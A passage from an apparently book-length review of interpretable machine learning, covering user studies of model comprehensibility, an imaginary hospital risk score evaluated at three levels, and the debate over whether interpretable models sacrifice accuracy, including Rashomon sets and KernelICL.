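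| Application-grounded | Specialists | The real job, or part of it | The model helps with that job | Whether it would help with a different job |

Simplified tasks are popular because lay people are cheaper and easier to recruit than doctors. Experimenters may ask people to predict a model's output or to choose the better of two explanations. The choice is weaker evidence, because people may prefer an explanation that misleads them. For tests with specialists, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with ones that people write for each other. If a model's explanation helps a doctor less than a colleague's note does, it has room to improve.

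A proxy measure is evidence of understanding only if experiments with people have linked the two. For example, cutting a decision tree from 40 leaves to 20 shows progress only if earlier experiments found that people make fewer mistakes with smaller trees on a similar task. Results on simplified tasks must likewise be linked to results on real ones, because a volunteer's ability to add up a risk score doesn't show that a doctor will treat patients better with it.

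Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the test should match the claim, so not every paper needs to run an experiment with doctors. A faster algorithm for finding small decision trees can be judged on the size of its trees, if someone has already validated size as a proxy for interpretability. They also accept proxies when a method is at an early stage or when an experiment on people would be unethical.

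### Counting rules, nodes and coefficients

Most proxy measures count the parts of a model. For a rule list, they count the rules and sometimes the conditions in them. The Broward County list, for example, has three rules and five conditions. For a decision tree, they count the nodes, including both tests and leaves. For a linear model, they count the features with non-zero coefficients.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) used the last two counts in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a large comparison of interpretable methods that focused mainly on accuracy and training time. They compared linear models only with other linear models, and trees only with trees, because they saw no consistent and objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model.

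No single conversion between tree nodes and linear coefficients works for every task. For example, a linear model with 13 non-zero coefficients and a tree with 13 nodes have the same count. If each test in the tree has two answers, the tree has six tests and seven leaves, and a typical case passes through about three tests. A reader needs all 13 coefficients to calculate the linear model's output for the same case. But to find out whether risk rises with age, the reader needs only the sign of one coefficient in the linear model, while the tree may require comparing several leaves.

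Counting a model's parts can mislead even when all the models are of one type, such as decision trees. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* concludes from user studies that measures based only on a model's complexity are too simple. Billa and colleagues used judgement as well as counts when they limited ordinary decision trees to a depth of six, because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. But a tree of depth six can still have 63 tests and 64 leaves, and only an experiment could show whether anybody can use one that size.

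### Which forms can people follow?

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats: decision tables, trees with two branches at each test, ordinary if-then rules, and rules whose conditions use weighted sums of features. A decision table lists the possible combinations of conditions so that exactly one entry fits each case. Business students used the formats to classify cases, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers measured the students' accuracy, speed and confidence, and decision tables did best.

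The students had never used any of the formats, so familiarity did not favour one over another. For the same reason, the results may not apply to people who work with such models every day. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues therefore tested both students and data mining experts in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016). Their survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as birds and reptiles. 52 of the 69 participants answered every question.

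| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 98% | 18 seconds |
| Say which facts would have to change to put it in another class | 88% | 27 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96% | 16 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that doesn't fly | 73% | 26 seconds |

Experts and students checked statements equally well, but on the hardest task experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. People need little training to follow a path through a decision tree, but more to learn something about animals from it. A test that asks people only to classify cases can therefore make a model look more useful than it is.

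The best predictor of difficulty was the depth of the deepest leaf a person had to reach to answer the question. In the classification task, greater depth significantly increased the answer time in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves mattered too, but mainly for questions that required reaching a deep leaf. This supports Lipton's distinction between a model's total size and the work needed for one prediction. But the largest tree had only 11 leaves, so the survey can't show how people would cope with 1,000.

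Piltaver and colleagues propose replacing the number of leaves with a weighted sum of their depths. One possible weight is the share of cases that end at each leaf. With that weight, a tree with four leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3 scores 1.5 if 70% of cases end at the first leaf and 10% at each of the others. It scores 2.7 if 70% end at one of the deepest leaves instead. The number of leaves is the same, but users have to read almost twice as many tests per case, on average, when most cases end at a deep leaf.

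In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for the kinds of complexity that slow people down most. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine had worked out which meals or medicines suited various aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge about aliens, so they had to use the rules to pick a suitable recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The researchers ran six experiments, recruited 150 people for each, and kept the 52 to 70 who got enough practice questions right.

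The experiments varied the number of lines, the number of items in each recommendation, the number of times a condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, sometimes with its own name. Each new concept added about six seconds to the answer time, and each extra line added about one second. Repeating a condition had no clear effect. The pattern was similar for meals and medicines.

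People took about 8 seconds longer for meals and 13 for medicines when the concepts were named than when the conditions were written out in full each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that putting some of the facts in separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. A method such as CORELS, which penalizes every rule equally, may therefore be penalizing the wrong thing. A fifth rule about age probably adds less work for the reader than a rule about "elevated risk category B", which the reader first has to look up.

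Extra complexity hardly affected accuracy in these experiments. This may be partly because the researchers excluded about 60% of their recruits, most of them for failing the practice questions, and told the rest to put accuracy before speed. Participants were less accurate when a question changed one of the facts, whatever the rules looked like. People who contest a decision often need to answer that kind of question, as Glenn Rodríguez did when he tried to show that a wrong entry had affected his parole.

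Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared three kinds of model in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. For the regression and the network, a worksheet set out every multiplication and addition, so participants needed only arithmetic. Participants first calculated the output for one case, then said what it would be if one input changed slightly, without going through the worksheet again. All the answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

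| | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case correct | 77% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| Changed case correct | 77% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% | 25% |

People were no better than chance at predicting how a small change would affect the network. On the original case, the difference between the network and logistic regression was too small to be reliable, probably because the two worksheets looked much alike. Perhaps most surprisingly, fewer than half of the participants got both answers right for logistic regression, which researchers routinely call interpretable, even though these models had at most five features.

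Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy that can apply to any kind of model: the number of operations a computer performs to produce one output. Following five tests in one of their trees takes 17 operations, and ten tests take 32. As the number of operations rose, people took longer on both the original case and the changed one, and some spent over half an hour on a network. But accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The researchers suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but only the networks were that large, so the difficulty could come from something else about networks.

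The best proxy may also depend on the data. Slack and colleagues describe a method by Lage and others that asks people to try out models while the algorithm is still searching for the best one. In experiments with decision trees, the search favoured fewer nodes on some datasets and shorter paths on others. Together with Piltaver's results, this suggests that developers should report path length as well as size, and treat both as provisional until people have used the model.

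### Predicting apartment prices with a visible model

People may be able to calculate a model's output without knowing when to rely on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 participants. They see interpretability as impossible to measure directly, but experimenters can change a model's size or hide its weights and then measure how people behave.

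In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. About a fifth of them had no model. Each of the others saw one of four displays of a linear regression, assigned at random. The regression used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the models' predictions were the same after rounding, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

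Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

The results differed for the three abilities.

- People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. This is what Lipton's idea of simulatability would suggest.
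- They did not follow the model more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Following it would have helped, because the participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's.
- People who saw the weights were worse at correcting the two mistaken prices than people who did not.

The researchers had not predicted who would be better at correcting the model's mistakes. Someone who understands a model might see where it goes wrong, but might also trust it more. In a further experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared when the display warned people that an apartment was unusual. This suggested a different explanation, that people had probably been so busy with the weights that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. When the researchers later analysed the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights also did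 worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices.

Another of the experiments suggests a remedy, which is to have people estimate the price before they see the model. Participants who did this and could see the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw the weights in the first two experiments. This design also let the researchers measure how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes the estimate to $1 million has moved halfway. On this measure too, a visible two-feature model had no meaningful advantage over a hidden eight-feature one.

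These results can be reconciled with the pneumonia case, in which doctors found a dangerous error because they could read the model. Those doctors inspected the whole model before anybody used it, and they knew how hospitals treat asthma. The participants in the apartment experiments were lay people who had to notice an odd case while making one estimate after another. Seeing a model's weights can therefore help people decide whether to approve it, even if it can distract the people who use it. The experiments also included only two apartments that the model got badly wrong, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of mistake.

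### Explanations that convince people too easily

A similar problem appears with images. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods with nearly 1,000 people. One method highlights, after the fact, the parts of an image that influenced an opaque network. The other three are models designed to be interpretable. One adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and two compare parts of the image with prototypes.

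In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers removed the class names so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Participants were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

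Even so, participants liked having explanations, and would have switched to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate. Asking users whether they like a model's explanations would therefore have given a much more favourable result than asking them to find its mistakes.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these tests for prototype models. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities such as similarity, which people do inconsistently. The display also grouped prototypes by class and left out the model's similarity values, so participants didn't follow the same process as the model. They might have done better if they had seen the real calculation.

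The objection is fair, but Kim and colleagues simplified the displays because the originals were too hard to use. One of the prototype models is a tree with 511 decision points, which early participants found overwhelming, so the researchers then asked people to make only the last two decisions. The simplified display could explain a poor result, but if a model needs such simplification, lay people can't follow it as designed. The task of choosing from four predictions also doesn't depend on similarity ratings, so that criticism has little effect on its result.

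Professionals make similar mistakes. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. They used either the curves of an additive model or SHAP, an after-the-fact method that divides a prediction among the features. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The additive model's curves show exactly how it calculates its output, so any misunderstanding of them came from the reader or the display, not from a poor approximation of the model.

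### Do interpretable models help specialists?

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum Using Interpretable Machine Learning*, ran a test closer to real clinical work. They trained a neural network to sort EEG recordings from intensive care into six patterns, including seizures, and to show similar recordings as evidence for each answer. Eight medical professionals classified 100 recordings with and without the model's help. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the model, and all eight improved.

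This is a large gain on a task that resembles clinical work. But the study compared having the model with having no help, so it does not show how much of the gain came from interpretability. An opaque model that printed only the name of the pattern might have helped as much. Barnett and colleagues found that their model classified recordings more accurately than a comparable opaque network, which is a good reason to use it but not evidence that interpretability helped the participants. The study also had few participants, who read stored recordings rather than treating patients.

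Other research suggests mixed results. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and co-workers on systems that advise clinicians. Very detailed explanations increased trust in the advice but also overreliance on it, while short explanations or none reduced both. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues wrote that explanations still did not reliably improve people's performance, citing 2025 work by Spillner and others. Overall, the evidence suggests that interpretable models can help people predict what a model will do, but whether people make better decisions depends on the display, the task and the user's knowledge.

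### Judging interpretability by what people do with it

Orgad and colleagues think researchers should treat this as a central question. They call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability research. They write mostly about neural networks, but their proposal applies equally well to a risk score.

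Actionability can be judged on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely researchers describe the action. "Doctors should recheck low-scoring patients who take drugs that slow the pulse" is more concrete than "This could make care safer." Validation is how well researchers have shown that the action works. The advice to recheck those patients would score low on validation until someone had tried it.

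For models that people use to make decisions, Orgad and colleagues list three things to measure: whether the explanations improve or speed up decisions, whether the intended users understand them, and whether they stay much the same when developers retrain the model or change the data slightly. Understanding has to be measured separately from correctness, because a nurse may be unable to use an explanation that describes the model exactly. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with simpler alternatives as well as with each other. For a risk score, the simplest alternative is to show only the predicted risk.

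Researchers have few incentives to do any of this, since they can publish a new method without showing that it is useful. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered them not actionable enough.

The main objection to judging research by its actionability is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be useful. In 2025, the computer scientist David Bau used this argument to defend curiosity-driven research. In 2021, for example, Geva and others proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, in which a pattern in the text retrieves stored information. They recommended no particular use for the idea, but other researchers later built on it to change individual facts in a model without retraining it. Orgad and colleagues cite this example and agree that exploratory work is necessary, but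 they want actionability to be one common standard among others.

That seems right for research, but a hospital about to use a model is choosing a tool for a known job, and it can test whether the tool does that job. An audit that finds nothing wrong is a harder case. The hospital goes ahead as planned, so by Orgad and colleagues' definition the audit led to no action, even though it could have prevented a disaster. It would be fairer to judge audits as a group, by how often they find faults and how serious those faults are.

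### Testing one hospital score at all three levels

Suppose a hospital has a score that predicts which emergency patients will become critically ill. A patient gets two points for a shock index (pulse divided by systolic blood pressure) of 0.9 or more, and one point each for age 75 or older, fever, low oxygen and confusion. The developers also have an eight-item version that is slightly more accurate. The hospital wants to know which version to use and whether doctors should see the points or only the predicted risk. The score and all the results below are imaginary.

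**Proxy measures.** The developers count five non-zero items in one version and eight in the other. They can compare these counts because both versions are scoring systems. They also count the items that need a definition or a calculation, such as the shock index, since Lage and colleagues found new concepts more burdensome than extra lines. Then they retrain the five-item version on 100 random samples of the records. If fever appears in only 55 of the 100 resulting scores, doctors should not read much into its presence in the final score.

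**Simplified tasks.** The hospital recruits 800 volunteers and randomly gives half of them each version. Everyone answers three questions:

1. What is this patient's total?
2. The patient's systolic pressure is 100. What happens to the total if the pulse falls from 120 to 80?
3. One of these four cards contains a typing error that changes the total. Which one?

With the five-item version, the answer to the second question is that the total falls by two, because the shock index drops from 1.2 to 0.8. The researchers record time as well as accuracy, because people may stay accurate by working more slowly. If about 80% of answers are correct, 400 people per version are enough to measure the difference between versions to within about 5.5 percentage points on each question. With 100 people per version, the margin would be about 11 points, and the study could easily miss a useful difference.

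Suppose the volunteers make about as many mistakes with either version but take twice as long with eight items as with five. The hospital chooses five because its doctors are short of time. But two versions are too few to validate the number of items as a proxy. To do that, the researchers would need to test several scores, with perhaps four to ten items, and check whether performance changes steadily with the number of items.

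In a test on the real task, ninety emergency doctors each read the records of 40 past patients and decide who needs close monitoring. A panel of specialists has already set the right answers, knowing what happened to the patients later. The score is misleading in eight of the cases. For example, one patient takes a beta blocker, which slows the pulse and so keeps the shock index low even when the patient is seriously ill.

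The researchers randomly divide the doctors into three groups of 30. One group sees no score, another sees only the predicted risk, and the third sees the predicted risk and the points for each item. As in the apartment experiments, the predictions are identical for everyone who sees them.

| Correct decisions | No score | Risk only | Risk and points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 cases where the score is a good guide | 70% | 82% | 82% |
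| 8 cases where the score is misleading | 65% | 45% | 58% |
| All 40 cases | 69% | 75% | 77% |

In this example, the score improves decisions overall but makes them worse when it is misleading. Seeing the points undoes about two-thirds of that harm, perhaps because a doctor who reads "shock index: 0 points" remembers the beta blocker. Without the middle group, the researchers would have credited the visible points with the whole improvement from 69% to 77%, most of which came from the prediction. If they had reported only the bottom row, they would have missed the harm done by misleading scores.

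Each group makes 240 decisions about misleading cases. If these decisions were independent, the margin of error for the difference between 45% and 58% would be about nine points. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, so the true margin is wider. The hospital should therefore repeat the test with more doctors before relying on this result. It could also add a group that records a decision before seeing the score, since a similar step in the apartment experiments seemed to help people catch mistakes.

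Past records can't show whether doctors would behave the same way on a busy night, so the last step is a trial on the wards. The hospital randomly chooses on which shifts doctors see the points and compares how quickly seriously ill patients receive treatment. If the results are the same with and without the points, the hospital may still want to publish them so that staff can audit the score and patients can contest it, but it shouldn't claim that the points improve care.

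## How much accuracy does an interpretable model give up?

The imaginary hospital chose a five-item score over a slightly more accurate eight-item version. Developers who choose a readable model over an opaque one may lose much more accuracy than that, or none at all. Researchers disagree about which outcome is more common, partly because their claims are about different things.

### What the two sides claim

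The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, wrote in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, later published a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no scale.

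In 2018, Rudin called it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This claim applies mainly to tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of prior offences. Rudin wrote that neural networks and boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees) often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a rule list. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes problem might need a black box, but had not come across one.

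*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) argues that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones in most noisy problems with tabular data. A problem is noisy when cases with the same features can have different outcomes, as when only one of two similar defendants is arrested again. Recognising objects in pictures is not noisy, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and complex neural networks perform best there.

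Rudin also thinks Breiman compared the wrong models. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but he was grading trees built by CART, an algorithm that adds one split at a time. Trees optimised as a whole can be much more accurate than CART trees and still fit on a sheet of paper, and so can additive models.

Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretability inherently requires giving up some expressivity, which is the range of functions a type of model can represent. A quadratic formula is more expressive than a straight line because it can represent every straight line (by setting the squared term to zero) and many curves as well. They advise scientists to choose the most interpretable model that is "just expressive enough" for the problem.

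Both claims can be true, because predicting well on one dataset doesn't require every function a complex model can represent. In an imaginary group of 1,000 people released from prison, 300 are under 25, and 180 of them are arrested again. Of the 700 who are older, 210 are. A model given only each person's age group is most accurate if it predicts arrest for the younger group and no arrest for the older one, which is right for 180 + 490 = 670 people. A network with a million weights can represent far more functions than this one rule, but with the same information it can't get more than 670 right.

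More information might help the network, but it might help a simple model just as much. If 100 of the older people have long criminal records and 60 of them are arrested again, a second rule that predicts arrest for all 100 raises the total number of correct predictions to 690. The network has an advantage only if the remaining patterns are too complex for a few rules but regular enough to recur in new data.

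### Why there may be a simple model among the good ones

Rudin's argument that such simple models often exist depends on the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a class that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If the best model gets 30% of cases wrong and the researcher accepts one more percentage point of error, the set contains every model that gets 31% or fewer wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the class that belong to the set.

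Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, explain the argument with something like a lottery:

1. Imagine a class of 100,000 models, of which 1%, or 1,000, are nearly as good as the best.
2. Suppose that 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and that they are spread through the class as if someone had drawn them at random.
3. Each simple model then has a 99% chance of not being among the good ones.
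4. The chance that all 526 miss is about 0.99 multiplied by itself 526 times, or 0.5%. At least one simple model is therefore almost certain to be good.

The result depends heavily on how many good models there are. The last two rows use the same arithmetic with fewer of them.

| Good models among 100,000 | Chance that at least one of 526 simple models is good |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99% |
| 100 | 41% |
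| 10 | 5% |

In practice, simple models are not a random sample, as the researchers acknowledge. They share the same restrictions, so they may all miss the same pattern. A second version of the argument replaces the assumption of random sampling with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple neighbour that makes similar predictions, and a small change in predictions must cause only a small change in error. For example, if swapping a complex model for its simple neighbour never adds more than half a percentage point of error, then any complex model within half a point of the best has a simple neighbour within one point of the best. The more of these complex models there are, and the more they differ from one another, the more simple models the Rashomon set must contain.

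This version is sounder, but its premise is close to its conclusion, because if simple models can imitate all the good complex ones, they can imitate the best one too. The researchers say that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice.

Rudin and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect test, in which developers run several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, on the same data. If all of them perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it's worth looking for a simple model in it. Running standard algorithms is much easier than searching for the best sparse model, so developers can use this test to decide whether to start that search.

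In their 2019 paper, Semenova and colleagues also trained increasingly complex models on 52 public datasets. In all 52, the best model's error on the training data fell at first and then levelled off. Beyond that point, the share of nearly-best models shrank as complexity increased. This is good evidence that people often use larger models than they need. But they compared small decision trees with large ones, or simple polynomials with complicated ones, so the results don't show that a small tree can match a neural network.

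### How noise favours simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a four-step explanation of why so many tabular datasets have large Rashomon sets.

First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of cases, and then a random 20% of the labels are reversed. The model now appears to be wrong about 26% of cases. These include the 8% that it got wrong and whose labels stayed the same, and the 18% that it got right but whose labels were reversed. The variance of the error, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

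Second, results from one set of records predict results on new cases less reliably. With 100 test cases, the typical sampling error in the measured error rate rises from 3 percentage points to 4.4. A complex model can fit many chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new cases.

Third, the analyst notices the gap between training and test accuracy and switches to simpler models. In a simulation of this step, cross-validation chose the depth of a CART tree on four real datasets with added noise. The more noise there was, the shallower the best tree became.

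Fourth, a larger share of the models in a simpler class are nearly as good as the best in that class. This held in tests on 19 datasets, using decision trees and linear models of different sizes. The number of possible trees grows very quickly with depth, and most of the additional trees are bad.

The fourth step compares simple models only with the best *simple* model, so a high ratio could mean that all of them are equally mediocre. The evidence that simple models can compete with complex ones comes from the third step, in which they do better on held-back data. But a random forest, which averages hundreds of deep trees, also reduces the effect of noise, and it is opaque. Noise is therefore a good reason to avoid an unrestrained complex model, but a weaker reason to avoid opaque models in general.

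In another experiment, Semenova and colleagues reversed up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the sparse trees that were nearly as good as the best. On average, the number of such trees rose as more labels were reversed. Earlier studies they cite found that 8% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are noisy, so the noise levels in the experiment are realistic. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like this one rather than on a general proof.

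### When no simple model is good enough

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concedes that cases with extremely small Rashomon sets are easy to construct. A lamp might have ten switches and light up only when an odd number of them are on. A decision tree that always predicts the lamp correctly has to test all ten switches on every path, which takes 1,024 leaves. If a path leaves out even one switch, its prediction is no better than a coin toss. The lamp's behavior has no noise, and no small tree comes close to the best one in accuracy.

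But an expert who knows how the lamp works could add the feature "an odd number of switches are on", and a tree with one test would then be perfect. Whether a simple model exists depends on the features as well as the data, so Rudin's claim should be limited to cases where the features are meaningful. When nobody knows which features to construct, an opaque model may be the only accurate one.

Noise also depends on what people have measured. Rearrest looks largely random when a model uses only age, sex and prior offences. With richer records it might look less random, and a complex model might then find more useful patterns.

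Finally, a model that is "nearly as good" can still be less accurate. At a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 500 more wrong predictions. The Rashomon argument can show that a simple model is likely to fall within the chosen tolerance, but it doesn't determine what tolerance is acceptable for the hospital.

### What gets lost between the input and the answer

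For models that reason with concepts, Barbiero and colleagues express the possible loss as an inequality:

*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*).

*Z* is the input, such as a photo, *C* is the set of concept scores computed from it, *Ŷ* is the model's answer, and *Y* is the correct answer. *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The concept scores can't reveal more about the correct answer than the input does, and the model's answer can't reveal more than the concept scores do.

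An imaginary greenhouse has photos of 300 seedlings, and a model must predict which will survive. 100 of them are in dry soil, 100 in moist soil and 100 in soaked soil. All the seedlings in dry or soaked soil die. In moist soil, 90 survive and the other 10 die of a fungus that is visible in the photos. The model's only concept is soil moisture.

| What the model can use | Most correct predictions possible |
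|---|---|
| The whole photo | 300 |
| Soil moisture, in any way | 290 |
| Soil moisture, with a single cut-off | 210 |

The model loses ten correct predictions because it has no concept for the fungus. If it has to use a single cut-off, it loses another 80, because it can't single out the middle group and does best by predicting that every seedling dies. An expert could recover all 90 by adding "fungus" as a concept and allowing a curve for moisture, and the model would still be easy for people to follow.

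The inequality uses ≤ rather than <, so it allows a loss of accuracy but doesn't require one. It also describes the best possible models, which training on limited data may not find. In Koh and colleagues' experiment on knee X-rays, the concept bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. The ordinary network received at least as much information from each image but had learned to use it less effectively.

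### Does a residual remove the trade-off?

If experts can't name the missing concept, developers can add a residual, an unrestricted part that also sees the input:

output = concept part + residual.

If both parts are trained together, the residual may learn everything directly from the photo, and the concept part then stops improving. Barbiero and colleagues prevent this by training the concept part only on its own errors. The residual then learns to correct the remaining errors without changing the concept part. In the greenhouse, the concept part would give every seedling in moist soil a 90% chance of survival. The residual would subtract 90 percentage points if it detected fungus and add 10 if it didn't, so the full model would get all 300 seedlings right.

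They also want the full model to respond to corrections as the concept part alone would. If changing a concept lowers the concept part's score by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by 0.5 too. Because such a model can in principle represent any function, they conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

The greenhouse example suggests that this goes too far. The residual reverses the prediction for only ten of the 300 seedlings, so any gain in accuracy comes from those ten, and nobody can read why their predictions changed. For any yes-or-no prediction, a residual can raise accuracy only by changing answers, and the reason for each change lies in the opaque part. The full model also violates Barbiero and colleagues' own premise that outputs depend only on shared concepts, since two seedlings with the same moisture score can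 get different answers. The concept part alone satisfies the premise, but adding the residual doesn't make that part more accurate.

Their results fit this reading. Their language models did far worse than an opaque model when they used concepts alone, and adding residuals closed most of the gap.

A separate residual is still better than one mixed in with the concepts. Users can switch it off, count how many answers change and ask a person to check those cases. If all ten seedlings whose answers change have white fuzz on their leaves, a gardener can name the missing concept, and the developers can move it into the readable part. Learning this about seedlings reduces the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

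### The evidence from tables

Billa and colleagues ran the largest comparison of interpretable models so far, with 16 method variants and 216 real datasets. Nine variants predicted quantities (regression) on 137 datasets, and seven sorted examples into two classes (classification) on the other 79. They tuned each method's settings and used four-fold cross-validation, which took more than 700,000 training runs.

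In regression, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were clearly the most accurate. Both can represent curves, so restricting a model to straight lines often does reduce accuracy, as Gambhir and colleagues' view would suggest. In classification, the best method varied from one dataset to the next, and measurable characteristics of the data, such as its size or how well a straight line separates the classes, didn't reliably predict which method would do best. This is what one would expect if the Rashomon sets are large. But the study included no opaque models, so all the interpretable ones could have been equally far behind a neural network.

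For that comparison, Billa and colleagues cite a study by Kruschel and co-workers that focused on additive models. They consider it strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but note that it left out other interpretable methods and used a narrower set of data.

Interpretable models have also roughly matched black boxes in individual cases. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted just as well, and an additive model that Rudin helped build won one of the prizes. In Laub and colleagues' test on car insurance, the restricted model was nearly as accurate as an unrestricted neural network. However, both results were reported by researchers who develop interpretable models, and they may be less likely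 to publish results in which their models do worse.

Rudin also objects that benchmarks keep the data fixed. In real projects, such as the New York power-grid project, people read the model, find mistakes in the data and train again, so an interpretable model may end up more accurate than a benchmark would suggest. This is an advantage, but developers could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train an opaque one on the cleaned data.

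### Pretrained models for tables

Opaque models for tables have improved recently. TabPFN is a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new cases without further training. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, matches the accuracy of complex combinations of models that take four hours to tune.

Very complex neural networks are now among the best methods for tabular data, so Rudin's 2025 claim that they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems is hard to defend for tabular data in general. But a large Rashomon set would also produce a tie between a pretrained network and a carefully tuned combination of other models.

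Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make such a network easier to inspect. They started with TabICL, a model similar to TabPFN, and replaced its last layer. Their version, KernelICL, works as follows:

1. The network converts every past case and the new case into a list of 512 numbers.
2. The model measures how close the new case is to each past case.
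3. It gives closer cases more weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
4. The prediction is the weighted average of the past outcomes.

For example, if three past patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and third had the disease, the predicted risk is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%.

The researchers tested the models on 55 two-class datasets. The last column of the table measures how widely the weights are spread. A value of 10% means the weights are about as spread out as equal weights on a tenth of the past cases.

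| Model | Mean accuracy | Spread of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaged over 32 versions of the data | 83.33% | None to see |
| TabICL, one version | 83.05% | None to see |
| TabICL, retrained like KernelICL but with an opaque last layer | 82.91% | None to see |
| KernelICL, weights that fall smoothly with distance | 82.87% | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, equal weights on a tuned number of nearest cases | 82.79% | 11.9% |
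| KernelICL, equal weights on the five nearest cases | 81.28% | 0.3% |

The main version of KernelICL is 0.46 percentage points less accurate than the best version of TabICL. Only 0.04 points of this come from making the weights visible. Another 0.14 come from the retraining, and 0.28 from using one version of the data instead of averaging over 32. The 0.28 points are also partly due to interpretability, because the researchers avoided averaging to keep the predictions readable. They found no statistically significant difference between KernelICL and the opaque networks. But these figures are averages over 55 datasets, and the loss could be larger on some of them.

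The weights are also hard to use at this level of accuracy, so there is still a trade-off between accuracy and the number of cases a user has to read. With 10,000 past cases, a spread of 28.6% is like an equal vote among 2,860 of them, which is too many for a doctor to look through to understand one prediction. A version that uses five cases is easy to inspect, but it is 1.6 points less accurate than the retrained network with an opaque last layer.

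Even five cases explain only part of the prediction. As with prototypes, a user can see which past patients the model used, but not why it treated them as similar. The network also has access to the past outcomes when it computes its 512 numbers for each patient. It could therefore place a new patient near diabetic patients because it has already classified this patient as probably diabetic, in which case the neighbours would illustrate the prediction more than explain it.

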